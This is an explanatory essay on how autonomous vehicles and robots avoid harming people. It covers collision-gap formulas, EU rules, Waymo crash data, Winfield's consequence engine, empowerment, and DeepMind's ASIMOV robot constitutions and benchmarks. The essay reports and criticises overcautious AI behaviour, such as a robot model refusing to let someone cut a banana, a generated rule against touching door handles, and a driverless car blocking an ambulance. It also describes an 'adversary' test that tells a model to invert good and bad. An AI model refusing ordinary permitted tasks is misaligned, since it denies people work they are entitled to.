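1. Assume that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as any car can (B).
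2. Assume that the follower takes ρ seconds to respond and, at worst, is accelerating (a) during that time.
3. Assume that the follower then brakes at a moderate rate it can certainly achieve (b).
4. Make the gap long enough that the two still don't touch.

With v for the follower's speed and u for the leader's, the minimum gap is

vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if that comes out negative. Take two cars at 50 km/h, with illustrative values of half a second for ρ, 2 m/s² for a, 4 for b and 8 for B. The gap is then 23 metres. If the designer assumes that the follower can also brake at 8 m/s², the gap shrinks to 9 metres. The formula cannot tell the designer which assumption is reasonable.

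When the gap becomes too short, for instance because a third car has squeezed in, the follower must brake until it is long enough again. Similar rules cover sideways distance, right of way and places with a limited view. Mobileye's researchers proved that no collisions would happen if everybody obeyed the rules. Since people don't, a car that obeys them can still crash, but somebody else will have broken a rule. This helps settle who was responsible. The prevention rule requires more, because a car that obeys Mobileye's rules can still injure a pedestrian who runs out faster than the model assumed.

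The EU regulation has its own safe-gap rules for turning and merging. To leave room for slower human reactions, they assume that an approaching driver with right of way takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at no more than 3 m/s². The automated car must therefore give a driver crossing its path at 50 km/h a time to collision of at least 3.8 seconds, whereas its own threshold at that speed is 1.41 seconds.

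### Keeping a way out

In 2003, the robotics researchers Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama introduced a more general idea, the inevitable collision state. A robot's state is its position, direction and speed at a given moment, and a collision is inevitable if every path the robot could take from that state ends in one. A car doing 50 km/h, 12 metres from a person it cannot steer around, is in such a state nearly a second before it hits them.

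The idea works as a filter on the trajectory planner, the software that compares possible paths several times a second and picks one. For each path, the filter tests a few escape manoeuvres from the state in which the robot would end up, such as braking straight ahead or braking while steering left or right. If at least one manoeuvre avoids a collision, the path is acceptable. Otherwise the planner discards it. No computer can try every possible manoeuvre, so the filter may reject a path that does have a way out, but it accepts a path only if it has found one.

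The concept of an inevitable collision state makes the prevention rule more precise. A moral dilemma on the road is an inevitable collision state in which different paths harm different people. A planner that never enters an inevitable collision state therefore never faces a dilemma, and it also avoids collisions in which every path would harm the same people.

The filter has to predict how everyone else will move. If it allows for everything a pedestrian might do, nearly every position in a crowd counts as an inevitable collision state, and the robot never sets off. In 2012 Sara Bouraine, Fraichard and Hassen Salhi settled for a weaker guarantee, that the robot will be standing still if a collision happens. This suits a delivery robot on a pavement, because people are rarely hurt much by walking into a stationary robot, but a stationary vehicle on a motorway is itself a danger.

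To be safe, the planner also has to assume that somebody is hidden behind any parked van. Using the EU's braking figures, a car can go no faster than 23 km/h if a person could emerge 5 metres ahead, and no faster than 13 km/h if the distance is 2 metres. On a street lined with parked cars, these limits would apply along the whole street.

### Limiting where and when a system may drive

Engineers call the conditions for which they designed a system its operational design domain. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer sets the limits of this domain. The system must detect conditions such as rain, snow, fog, poor light, the type of road and, where relevant, the edge of its permitted area. It must also predict when it will leave its domain. When it reaches the boundary, it must stop in the safest possible place, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s².

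Such limits matter on slippery roads because the avoidance threshold applies whatever the weather. On a surface that allows braking at only 3 m/s², a car at 50 km/h needs a time to collision of 2.6 seconds, but the regulation allows only 1.41 seconds. Slowing down doesn't close the gap, since the allowed time falls with speed. At 30 km/h the car needs 1.6 seconds and has 0.94. Read literally, the rule obliges the manufacturer to keep the car off such roads unless it can avoid collisions by steering.

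Vehicles that operate within tight limits can be held to stricter safety requirements. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space. The system may not exceed 30 km/h, and its manufacturer must set a lower maximum where the site requires one. With speed restricted in this way, the avoidance threshold does not apply, and the car must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in its path ahead. A car park with pillars will probably need a maximum well below 30 km/h, as the figures for the parked van suggest. The European Commission is also lifting the cap of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type, starting with valet parking, where preventing collisions is easiest. The United Nations adopted its own regulation on automated driving in June 2026, according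 to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

### Crash records of driverless fleets

The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes with those of human-driven passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

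| Crashes with | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

The counts in the top two rows follow from Waymo's percentages. The intervals are simple Poisson estimates that treat the human rate as exactly known, so they account for chance but not for errors in the comparison. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports similar results from an earlier study at about 56 million miles, including 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

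Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas, excluding motorways. Waymo had to report even trivial scrapes, which human drivers seldom report, so the researchers read every report and counted only the crashes for which they judged a reasonable person would have called the police. That left 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

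This smaller sample contains only one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes, too few to draw firm conclusions about either group. The interval for cyclists runs from about a third of the human rate to nearly four times it. There were no deaths, but human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over the same distance, so the zero count doesn't show that Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower. Waymo still gives no separate figure for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

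The average for human drivers includes drunk and distracted drivers, and old cars. Limiting the comparison to newer cars makes little difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for the latest generation of human-driven cars.

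Empty taxis explain part of the gap in injuries. In 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, nobody was in the Waymo car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examines crashes from all American operators and finds that empty vehicles account for about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. Empty cars also prevent one kind of dilemma, because they have no passenger whose safety could conflict with a pedestrian's.

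None of these records shows whether a car had a harmless option when it crashed, so nobody can count the dilemmas directly, but the records do give a rough upper limit. If a dilemma means that every available action harms someone, each one should end in an injury. Waymo's cars had 183 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles, so they would have faced at most one dilemma per 1.5 million miles. An American who drives 13,500 miles a year would take over a century to cover that distance.

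The true figure is probably far lower. In 28 of the 64 crashes in the independent study, the Waymo car had already stopped, so those crashes involved no choice by the car about whom to hit. Jang found the same pattern across operators. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the automated vehicle was stationary in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles in the same position.

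The ceiling leaves out crashes that a car causes without touching anyone, and near misses in which every option was risky but nobody got hurt. It also doesn't cover driving on motorways or in snow. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so a few dilemmas could still occur every week without exceeding the ceiling.

The records also can't show which method of prevention reduced crashes, because Waymo's cars differ from human drivers in their sensors, attention, obedience to speed limits and choice of roads all at once. The differences between crash types offer a clue. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, while front-to-rear crashes, which a car can do much less to prevent when it is hit from behind, fell by only 48%.

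### Braking or swerving

Some collisions will remain unavoidable, but the philosopher Rebecca Davnall argues that even these rarely present a real choice. In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019), Davnall reduces the familiar stories about schoolchildren, grandmothers and tunnels to one generic case. A well-maintained car detects an imminent collision and can either brake in a straight line or swerve while braking. Either way, it will hit something other than another vehicle on the road. Davnall concludes that the car should always brake in a straight line.

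The argument depends on risk. In a trolley problem, the outcomes are certain, but on the road a small change in speed or angle can decide whether a pedestrian lives. If the obstacle is within the car's stopping distance, any swerve that might miss it has to be sharp, and a sharp swerve may make the car lose its grip. An uncontrolled car is especially dangerous in a place so crowded that every path ends in a collision. To justify that danger, the software would need detailed information about whom it would hit and how badly, which Davnall thinks it will almost never have. The choice is therefore between the fairly controlled harm of braking and the open-ended harm of swerving, rather than between two known harms. Davnall quotes an engineer at Google's X project who had already said that the answer is almost always "slam on the brakes".

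The worked example supports this at 12 metres and 50 km/h. If the tyres can provide 6 m/s² in any direction and steering takes as long to begin as braking, a car that uses all its grip to steer moves about 1.1 metres sideways before it reaches the person, barely enough to miss someone standing in the middle of its path. The car is also still travelling at about 50 km/h, rather than the 34 km/h it would have reached by braking, and is heading towards anyone beside the road.

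At 15 metres, however, swerving moves the car about 2 metres, enough to clear the person, while braking alone ends in an impact at 27 km/h. If the next lane is empty, the car should swerve. Davnall only considers cases where the swerve also hits something, so this example doesn't refute Davnall's argument. But an engineer who took "always brake" as a general rule would make some avoidable collisions unavoidable. The EU regulation lists evasive steering beside braking as an emergency measure. It lets a system switch from avoiding a collision to softening it only if the manufacturer can demonstrate that this is safer.

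A car can also brake and steer at the same time. In the simplest model of a tyre, a car that uses 90% of its grip to brake still has 44% left for steering, because the two forces act at right angles. In the 12-metre case, such a car would reach the person at 36 km/h instead of 34, but two thirds of a metre further to one side. That could be enough to miss someone at the edge of its path. The word "always" therefore looks too strong, and the case against swerving is much better for violent swerves than for slight ones.

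The argument about missing knowledge has probably weakened since 2019 too. Injuries are still hard to estimate, but telling one person from a group of five is much easier than telling an eight-year-old from an eighty-year-old. If five people are ahead and one is to the side, a modest swerve might carry less total risk, even with some loss of grip. Davnall also sets aside most cases with a second vehicle, including an oncoming truck.

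Nyholm (2023) points out in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* that philosophers still disagree about whether trolley cases help at all. Geoff Keeling has defended them as a way to find out which moral considerations matter, even if no car ever meets a pure one. Johannes Himmelreich would rather look at ordinary situations, such as approaching a crossing with a blocked view. Himmelreich's cases are more useful for the prevention rule because the car can still slow down.

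### The cost of caution

Driving more slowly makes trips longer. A kilometre takes 72 seconds at 50 km/h, two minutes at 30, and more than four and a half minutes at the 13 km/h that a street full of parked cars might require. Passengers who find this too slow may drive themselves instead, and by Waymo's figures human drivers have five to six times as many injury crashes per mile as its robot taxis. Suppose a new rule made the taxis 10% safer but also slower. If just over 2% of their miles went back to human drivers, the extra crashes would cancel the benefit, and a designer who counted only the taxis' collisions would miss this.

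A car that stops whenever it is unsure can also get in the way. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) describes a driverless Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Such delays rarely appear in the crash reports that companies send to the federal government, so if a patient died because an ambulance came late, the fleet's safety record would usually not change.

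Moving out of the way can also be dangerous. In 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her as it tried to pull over. Teoh and colleagues count this among the crashes that were enough to shut down a company's programme. Clearing the road after a collision is usually sensible, but only once the system has established that nobody is under the car.

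The evidence so far suggests that cautious cars are rear-ended less often than other cars, although people often worry that they will brake abruptly and cause others to run into them. In the independent study, other drivers rear-ended Waymo cars 40% less often than they rear-ended each other, though the interval around that estimate just includes no difference. Waymo's later figures show 88 front-to-rear injury crashes where 169 would be expected. Still, those 88 are nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, so a car that gives drivers behind it more warning could prevent many crashes.

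Extra traffic is another way to shift risk onto others. Waymo argues that its service could cause a net increase in crashes only by raising total traffic by over 80%. That figure doesn't follow from an 82% reduction. If the taxis replace human driving, injury crashes would increase only if the taxis drove more than five miles for each mile they replaced. But a taxi that replaces a walk or a train journey, or drives around empty, adds risk to the road with every mile.

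The EU regulation offers one standard for how much caution is reasonable. It defines an unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk, for occupants and other road users together, above that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. Because the standard combines these risks, a vehicle could meet it by making passengers much safer even if cyclists became slightly less safe. The cyclists would then have a fair complaint. Regulators can detect such a shift in risk only if operators publish their crashes and miles in enough detail, and Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo was the only American operator whose mileage figures allowed a comparison.

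## Robots that predict harm before they act

Engineers and officials build the prevention rule into a vehicle in advance when they choose its speed limits and safe distances. A robot can also store a rule against harm and check each action against it just before moving. To do this, it must predict how the action will affect people. Early experiments used a small simulator to make these predictions. Newer robots use language models, which can take the rule in plain English.

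### The consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe a robot with a simulation of itself and its surroundings, which they call a consequence engine. Every half second, the software runs this loop:

1. List the robot's possible next actions, about 30 in all.
2. Simulate each action ten seconds ahead, including how people nearby will move.
3. Score the danger of each outcome to the robot and to each person, for instance from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
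4. Remove the bad actions.
5. Pass the rest to the robot's ordinary controller, which acts.

The simulator runs about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it can simulate 300 seconds of movement, enough for 30 actions of ten seconds each.

In the paper's example, a robot and a woman are both heading for a hole, and the robot has four possible actions.

| Action | Danger to robot | Danger to woman | Predicted result |
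|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | she falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | they collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | she falls in |

In step 4, if the woman is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for her. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her, which keeps her out of the hole. Winfield and colleagues note that this closely matches Asimov's First Law, since the robot normally avoids hitting people but will hit someone to prevent something worse.

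Read literally, the rule puts the person first even when she gains very little, so a robot would drop into the hole just to save her from a stubbed toe. That follows Asimov's ranking and is probably acceptable for a cheap robot, but less so for one carrying another patient's medicine.

In a Robohub article, Winfield describes the engine as a governor that determines "what not to do". This describes collision avoidance well but is incomplete for rescues. The robot can only attempt a rescue if moving towards the person is on its list of possible actions, and if the rule removes every other action, the engine has in effect determined what the robot must do. In the experiments, the software also gave extra weight to actions that moved the robot towards anyone in danger.

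The engine evaluates actions only by their results. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* says this approach is practical because a simulator can estimate consequences, while it is much harder to see how to build a robot that reasons from duties or virtues.

### One person in danger, then two

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on small wheeled robots in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres, with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. A second robot represented the human and could not sense the hole, but it turned away from obstacles. Cameras tracked the robots, and the simulator ran on a laptop connected by Wi-Fi.

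On its own, the robot avoided the hole every time. When the proxy human headed for the hole, the robot left its route and got in the way, and every time the proxy turned aside. The success depended partly on the proxy's simple behaviour, because a person in a hurry might step around the robot.

The third trial added another proxy, at the same distance from the hole as the first. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Winfield (2014) gives the results of 33 runs:

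- The robot saved one proxy in 16 runs.
- It saved both in 3 runs.
- It saved neither in 14 runs, although there was clearly time to save one.

The engine has no memory. Every half second it starts again from the current positions, and when two proxies are in equal danger it has no basis for choosing between them. The robot would start towards one, turn towards the other, and run out of time, which Winfield calls dithering. In the successful runs, small differences in starting position or timing led the engine to detect danger to one proxy first, and the robot was already on its way when the engine detected danger to the other.

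Over the 33 runs, the robot saved 22 of 66 proxies. If it had picked one proxy at the start of each run and kept going, it should have saved at least 33. In 14 runs it saved neither, so it failed even in the duty to save one or the other.

Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for breaking the tie because they considered it a question for ethics rather than engineering. That is a fair division of labour, but almost any rule, even "always go left", would have saved more proxies.

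A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Asimov had already suggested a solution. In the novel *The Robots of Dawn*, a modern robot that finds two harms exactly equal picks one at random and sticks to its choice. A robot that decides by lottery has to draw once and remember the result, because if it drew again every half second, it would head the same way for four seconds in only one case out of 128.

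The trial also shows that this kind of prediction comes late. The engine predicts ten seconds ahead, and a proxy moves 70 centimetres in that time. A fence around the hole would have saved both proxies in every run.

### A separate layer for ethics

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, used two small humanoid NAO robots. One again played the human, while the other had an "Ethical Layer", separate software that checked the ordinary controller's plans about once a second. Engineers can inspect such a layer without understanding the rest of the robot.

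The arena contained two tables, one marked as dangerous. The layer used the direction of the proxy's gaze to work out which table the proxy was heading for. It then compared up to five destinations for the robot: the two tables and three points on the proxy's predicted path. It discarded any destination the robot could not reach before the proxy.

For each destination, the layer predicted how far from the danger the proxy would end up. With this distance d in metres, the proxy's safety score was

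1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

This gives 0.08 at the dangerous spot, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at half a metre. At 0.75 or below (within about 36 centimetres), the option's value depended only on the proxy's safety. Above 0.75, the layer scored the option on whether the robot would be obeying an order and how safe the robot itself would be, with more weight on obedience. The formula follows the order of Asimov's laws.

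Four experiments checked that order of priority. With no orders and nobody in danger, the robot avoided the dangerous table. When the proxy ordered it to go there, it went. When the proxy walked towards the danger, the robot stopped it, even though the robot also had to go close to the danger. In the last experiment, the robot had orders to go to the safe table while the proxy walked towards the dangerous one. The robot stopped the proxy first and then went to the safe table.

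The layer imposed its best option only if that option beat the next best by at least 0.2. This margin stops the robot from changing course because of measurement noise, but if two people were in equal danger, neither rescue would lead by 0.2, so the layer would impose nothing and the robot would carry on to its original goal. Vanderelst and Winfield had only one proxy, so they did not test this case. A better design might let the robot make its first choice on any difference, or at random if the options are equal, and require a margin only for changing that choice.

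Vanderelst and Winfield later found that people could turn the same machinery to bad ends.

Other researchers have tried to prove that the rule inside such a robot works as intended. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) covers this work for the wheeled robots. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that the method replaced the numerical scores with logical comparisons of how bad each outcome was and who suffered it. Such a proof can show that the software always picks the right action given its predictions, but not that the predictions are right. The wheeled robot assumed that each proxy would continue in a straight line, and this worked because the robot checked again every half second.

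*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) describes a design that replaces Asimov's laws with actual law. A world model, software that predicts the next state of the surroundings, supplies the facts for a set of legal rules. The rules constrain the robot's motion planner, so it rejects illegal actions before the robot carries them out. The logic allows rules to have exceptions, which helps when two rules conflict.

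### Keeping people's options open

All of these robots need someone to define harm for them. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes a measure that requires no list of dangers and no understanding of human language. Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) describes their approach as working from the bottom up rather than starting from a philosophical definition of good behaviour.

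Empowerment is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry to its future sensor states:

E = max I(A; S′)

A is the agent's action, S′ is what its sensors register afterwards, and I is the mutual information between them in bits. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing among the actions. If each action's result is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can bring about and tell apart.

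Suppose a robot on a grid can stay where it is or move one square in any of four directions. In the open, it has five possible results, so its empowerment is 2.3 bits. In a corner, where walls block two of the moves, it has three results, or 1.6 bits. At the bottom of a hole, it has one result, or 0 bits. A robot that keeps its empowerment high will avoid the hole even if nobody has told it that holes are bad.

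Salge and Polani apply the measure in three ways, with aims similar to those of Asimov's laws. The robot protects itself by preserving its own empowerment. It protects its human partner by preserving that person's empowerment, which injury or entrapment would reduce. It also stays responsive to what the human does. Salge and Polani tested the idea in proof-of-principle scenarios.

Empowerment is useful for the prevention rule because it falls before anything goes wrong. A delivery robot that enters a narrow corridor between two patients loses options with every metre, and a planner that counted them might wait outside or take another route. Measuring empowerment resembles testing for inevitable collision states, but it gives a gradual warning instead of a yes or no. It also discourages overprotection. A robot that only minimised injuries might lock its owner indoors, but protecting her empowerment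 would rule this out because it takes away her options.

But empowerment counts options regardless of whether any of them is acceptable. A car with five possible paths, each of which hits a different person, has more empowerment than a car that can only brake in an empty lane. Counting the pedestrians' empowerment as well would correct this example, since an injured pedestrian loses options. The calculation also requires much more computation as the robot looks further ahead. Five possible moves at each of ten steps make nearly ten million sequences.

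Adding up the empowerment of several people creates a harder problem, because the total depends on how much each person can do. Suppose two swimmers are drowning and the robot can save only one. Back on land, one would have 16 distinguishable options (4 bits) and the other, who uses a wheelchair, would have 8 (3 bits). A robot that maximised the total would save the first. The measure would then be a score of each person's worth, which Nagler, van den Hoven and Helbing wanted to rule out. If the robot instead aimed for a minimum level of empowerment for everybody, it would treat the swimmers alike but face the same tie as before. Empowerment is therefore more promising for prevention than for deciding between people.

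### Rules written in English

In 2009, roboticists said they could not build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws are in English, and asked "how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind quote this remark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* and note that it no longer applies. A model that processes language and images can be given the rules at the start of its instructions and used to judge whether an action breaks them. They call such a set of rules a constitution.

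They wanted rules that cover everyday dangers, such as serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, so they had models write the rules from pictures:

1. Take an ordinary photograph of a home or office from a robot's camera or a person's head-mounted one.
2. Ask a model to suggest a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and have an image generator make the change.
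3. Ask the model for several situations that fit the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each.
4. Ask it for rules that would prevent the bad ones.

The chainsaw picture produced the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". The next stage goes through thousands of such rules and keeps a new one only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and it causes no ethical conflict.

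In a third stage, a model invents a case in which following a rule would be wrong, amends the rule to deal with it, and repeats this until it finds no more cases. Sermanet and colleagues apply the process to the First Law, which might stop a robot surgeon from operating because surgery injures the patient. The amendment lets the robot act to minimise harm.

The surgeon clearly needs that exception, but an instruction to minimise harm would also make a car hit one person rather than five. An amendment written for one patient can unintentionally settle the trolley problem in the utilitarian way that the equal-opportunity rule rejects. Reviewers should test the amended rules on cases with more than one potential victim.

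### How Asimov's laws scored

The same project produced the ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of test questions. Some pair a picture with an instruction, some come from American hospital injury records, and others are dilemmas, including stories from science fiction. The evaluation set has 2,273 actions or instructions, and people labelled 1,140 of them as desirable or undesirable. The model is given a constitution, classifies each instruction as violating it or not, and scores a point when its answer matches the human label.

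Sermanet and colleagues also ran an "adversary" test on each constitution, in which the prompt tells the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still follow the constitution strictly. This test shows how much guidance comes from the rules rather than from the model's own sense of right and wrong. The researchers compared 339 constitutions using Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Constitution | Normal | Adversary | Average |
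|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Nine rules from Anthropic | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Asimov's laws do surprisingly well in the normal test. The best generated set of rules beats them by 2.6 points, or about 30 answers if every label counts equally. Some of that lead is probably luck, because the set was the best of 339 candidates. The three-word constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3%, slightly more than Asimov's laws. A capable model can evidently answer most of these questions correctly, and the wording of the rules makes little difference.

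The adversary test separates the constitutions much more clearly. Asimov's laws depend on the word "harm", which a model with inverted values can misread, but a rule against leaving a fenced area needs no interpretation. The row without a constitution is not a fair comparison, as Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge, because that model had to classify an instruction as desirable or undesirable without any rules.

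Amendment helped most generated constitutions. One set of 32 rules rose from an average of 68.7% to 80.6% after five rounds. But amendment made Asimov's laws worse, perhaps because each exception gave the model more to interpret. The winning constitution has about 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a novel, which slows the robot down and makes careful human review unlikely. The 32-rule set in the table is 24 times shorter and scores only two points lower.

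Specific rules can also be silly. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. Another generated rule barred robots from touching door handles without adult supervision. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no constitution is perfect and that people should edit each one for the place where the robot will work.

Many of the generated rules are small prevention rules, such as reporting hazards or moving slowly near people. Under one constitution, the robot must ask for human oversight when there is a conflict. That is sensible when two patients want help with breakfast, but there is no time for it in the last second before a collision. A high score also cannot show that a robot would choose fairly between two people, because the score measures agreement with human labels on whether an instruction is undesirable. In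 a true tie, neither choice deserves that label more than the other.

### Newer tests

In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark of 319 written scenarios, 287 short videos and 164 pictures, each picture paired with a physical limit of the robot. They tested the leading models of September 2025 on it.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% accuracy when asked in writing which injury was most likely. They were less accurate at predicting the effects of an action. The best models scored 74% on whether an action would raise or lower the risk, and 66% on how severe the likely injury would be afterwards. Winfield's engine uses a simulator to predict these effects, and the results suggest that a language model could benefit from one too.

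The models were worse at recognising risks in video than in text. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 40 percentage points and Claude's by 27. When the models had to identify the last moment at which a robot could still prevent an injury, Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by about 0.75 seconds on average and came within half a second in 56% of the videos.

The models did worst on the robot's own limits. Given a picture and a rule such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", they had to point to objects the robot could safely handle, but they pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. More time to reason helped, and models that Jindal and colleagues trained for the task did best. Even with a good constitution, a robot that misjudges what it can lift may drop a heavy box on someone.

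ASIMOV-2.0 dropped written scenarios on which its five human raters disagreed too much. This makes the remaining answers more reliable, but it also tends to remove cases where reasonable people disagree about what to do. The benchmark therefore tests whether a robot can see and prevent ordinary accidents, and is of little use for assessing the equal-opportunity rule.

Judging an instruction is also different from moving safely. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the field, describes SAFE-SMART, a benchmark that turns written safety requirements into formal logic and checks a robot's recorded path against them. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's robots also combine methods, with a model that reasons about safety and, beneath it, conventional systems for avoiding collisions.

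The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, dates from July 2026. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that it tests a model that plans a robot's work and calls other software to move the robot. The model has to refuse unsafe calls, predict whether a task is possible, and ask a human when it is unsure. These tests are closer to the prevention rule than the earlier ones, because a robot that declines an impossible task will not get stuck halfway through it.

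In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Hansen and Xu report that the new planning model stops a humanoid robot when a person comes near and lets it resume work once the area is clear. Stopping is usually the right way to avoid injuring someone, but it satisfies only the first half of Asimov's First Law, which also forbids a robot from allowing harm through inaction. A robot that always stops near people would have let every one of Winfield's proxies fall into the hole.

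Google DeepMind currently bars customers by contract from using the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transportation, according to its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). Those are the settings where a robot would be most likely to have to choose between people.

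## Drawing lots when someone must be harmed

When a car must hit either one person or five, the equal-opportunity rule requires it to treat all six alike. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what treating people alike involves, mostly using examples about rescuers and medicines. Some think the fair response is to toss a coin, and others think it is to save the five.

### Three meanings of equal opportunity

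Treating people equally could mean giving each person equal weight, which a car that always spares the five can do. It could also mean giving each of the six an equal chance of survival, which requires a lottery.

In debates about jobs and education, equal opportunity has a third meaning. At a minimum, it requires employers to judge applicants on merit. The American philosopher John Rawls went further, arguing that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever their parents' class. A hospital that chose its surgeons by lot would violate both standards. Neither standard helps decide whom a car should hit, since nobody earns a place outside its path by merit. Rawls's idea is more useful for the prevention rule, because a child's chance of surviving the walk to school should not depend on whether her parents can afford to live on a street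 with a pavement.

Nagler and Helbing combine equal weight for each person with some form of equal chance. Their reasons mostly concern personal traits. They object to putting children before elderly people, women before men, or athletes before overweight people, because this would abandon the principle of equality on which many constitutions rest. A car could ignore all such traits and still save the larger group, so ignoring group size needs a separate argument.

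### Why one might toss a coin

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) imagines owning a life-saving drug that six strangers need. One of them, David, will die unless he gets the whole supply, while each of the other five needs only a fifth of it. Taurek would toss a coin to decide between David and the five, though most people think the owner should save the five. He would still toss it if he could save fifty people instead of David.

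Suppose the drug belongs to David. He can keep it without wronging anyone, since none of the five has a claim to it. Taurek argues that if David may put his own survival first, any other owner of the drug may take David's side, so nobody has a duty to save the five just because there are more of them.

People usually reply that five deaths are worse than one, and Taurek asks for whom they are worse. Someone rescuing valuables from a fire sensibly goes to the room with five of them, because their total value to the owner is what matters. A person's death matters mainly because of what that person loses, and none of the five loses more because four others die too. Since each person would lose the same amount, he thinks a coin toss would "best express my equal concern and respect for each person".

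This supports the equal-opportunity rule less than it seems to. Taurek would give the drug to David if David were a friend, and tosses the coin only because he has no preference. A carmaker could use the same reasoning to favour its customers. Doggett, in *What Is Wrong with Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, also doubts that Taurek thinks the toss is morally required, and notes that the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought one could save the few without tossing a coin. A rule requiring robots to draw lots would therefore probably go further than Taurek, the best-known defender of drawing lots, did.

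In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) rejects the step from what David may do to what other people may do. David may save himself because the life at stake is his own. This permission is agent-relative, meaning it depends on who is choosing, so a stranger does not have it. A robot would not have it either, since it has no life of its own to put first.

Parfit also defends adding up losses. A person can sensibly judge that having fifty minor headaches would be worse than having one migraine. If fifty people have one headache each, there is about as much suffering as if one person had all fifty, even though nobody feels all of it. On Taurek's view, harm to one person is as bad as the same harm to a million people, which hardly anyone believes. Parfit concludes that more people count for more because each person counts for one.

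The conclusion doesn't follow from equal weight alone. A committee that requires unanimity also gives each member one vote, yet its majority cannot overrule a single objector. The answer depends on whether losses add up, and Parfit has the better argument on that question.

Parfit also shows that a lottery needs a limit. Suppose a rescuer can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. A coin toss would give the second stranger a chance of keeping the arm, but the first would die half the time. Parfit thinks that risk of death outweighs the fairness of the toss, while Taurek would permit the rescuer to save the arm. Nagler and Helbing don't discuss unequal harms. Taken literally, their rule would require a car to toss a coin between breaking one pedestrian's arm and killing another, so it should cover only harms of roughly equal severity.

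### The price of a lottery

If the car always saves the five, one person dies. In a weighted lottery with one ticket per person, the five survive in five cases out of six, so the expected number of deaths is 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 5 = 1.67. A coin toss between the two groups gives 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 5 = 3.

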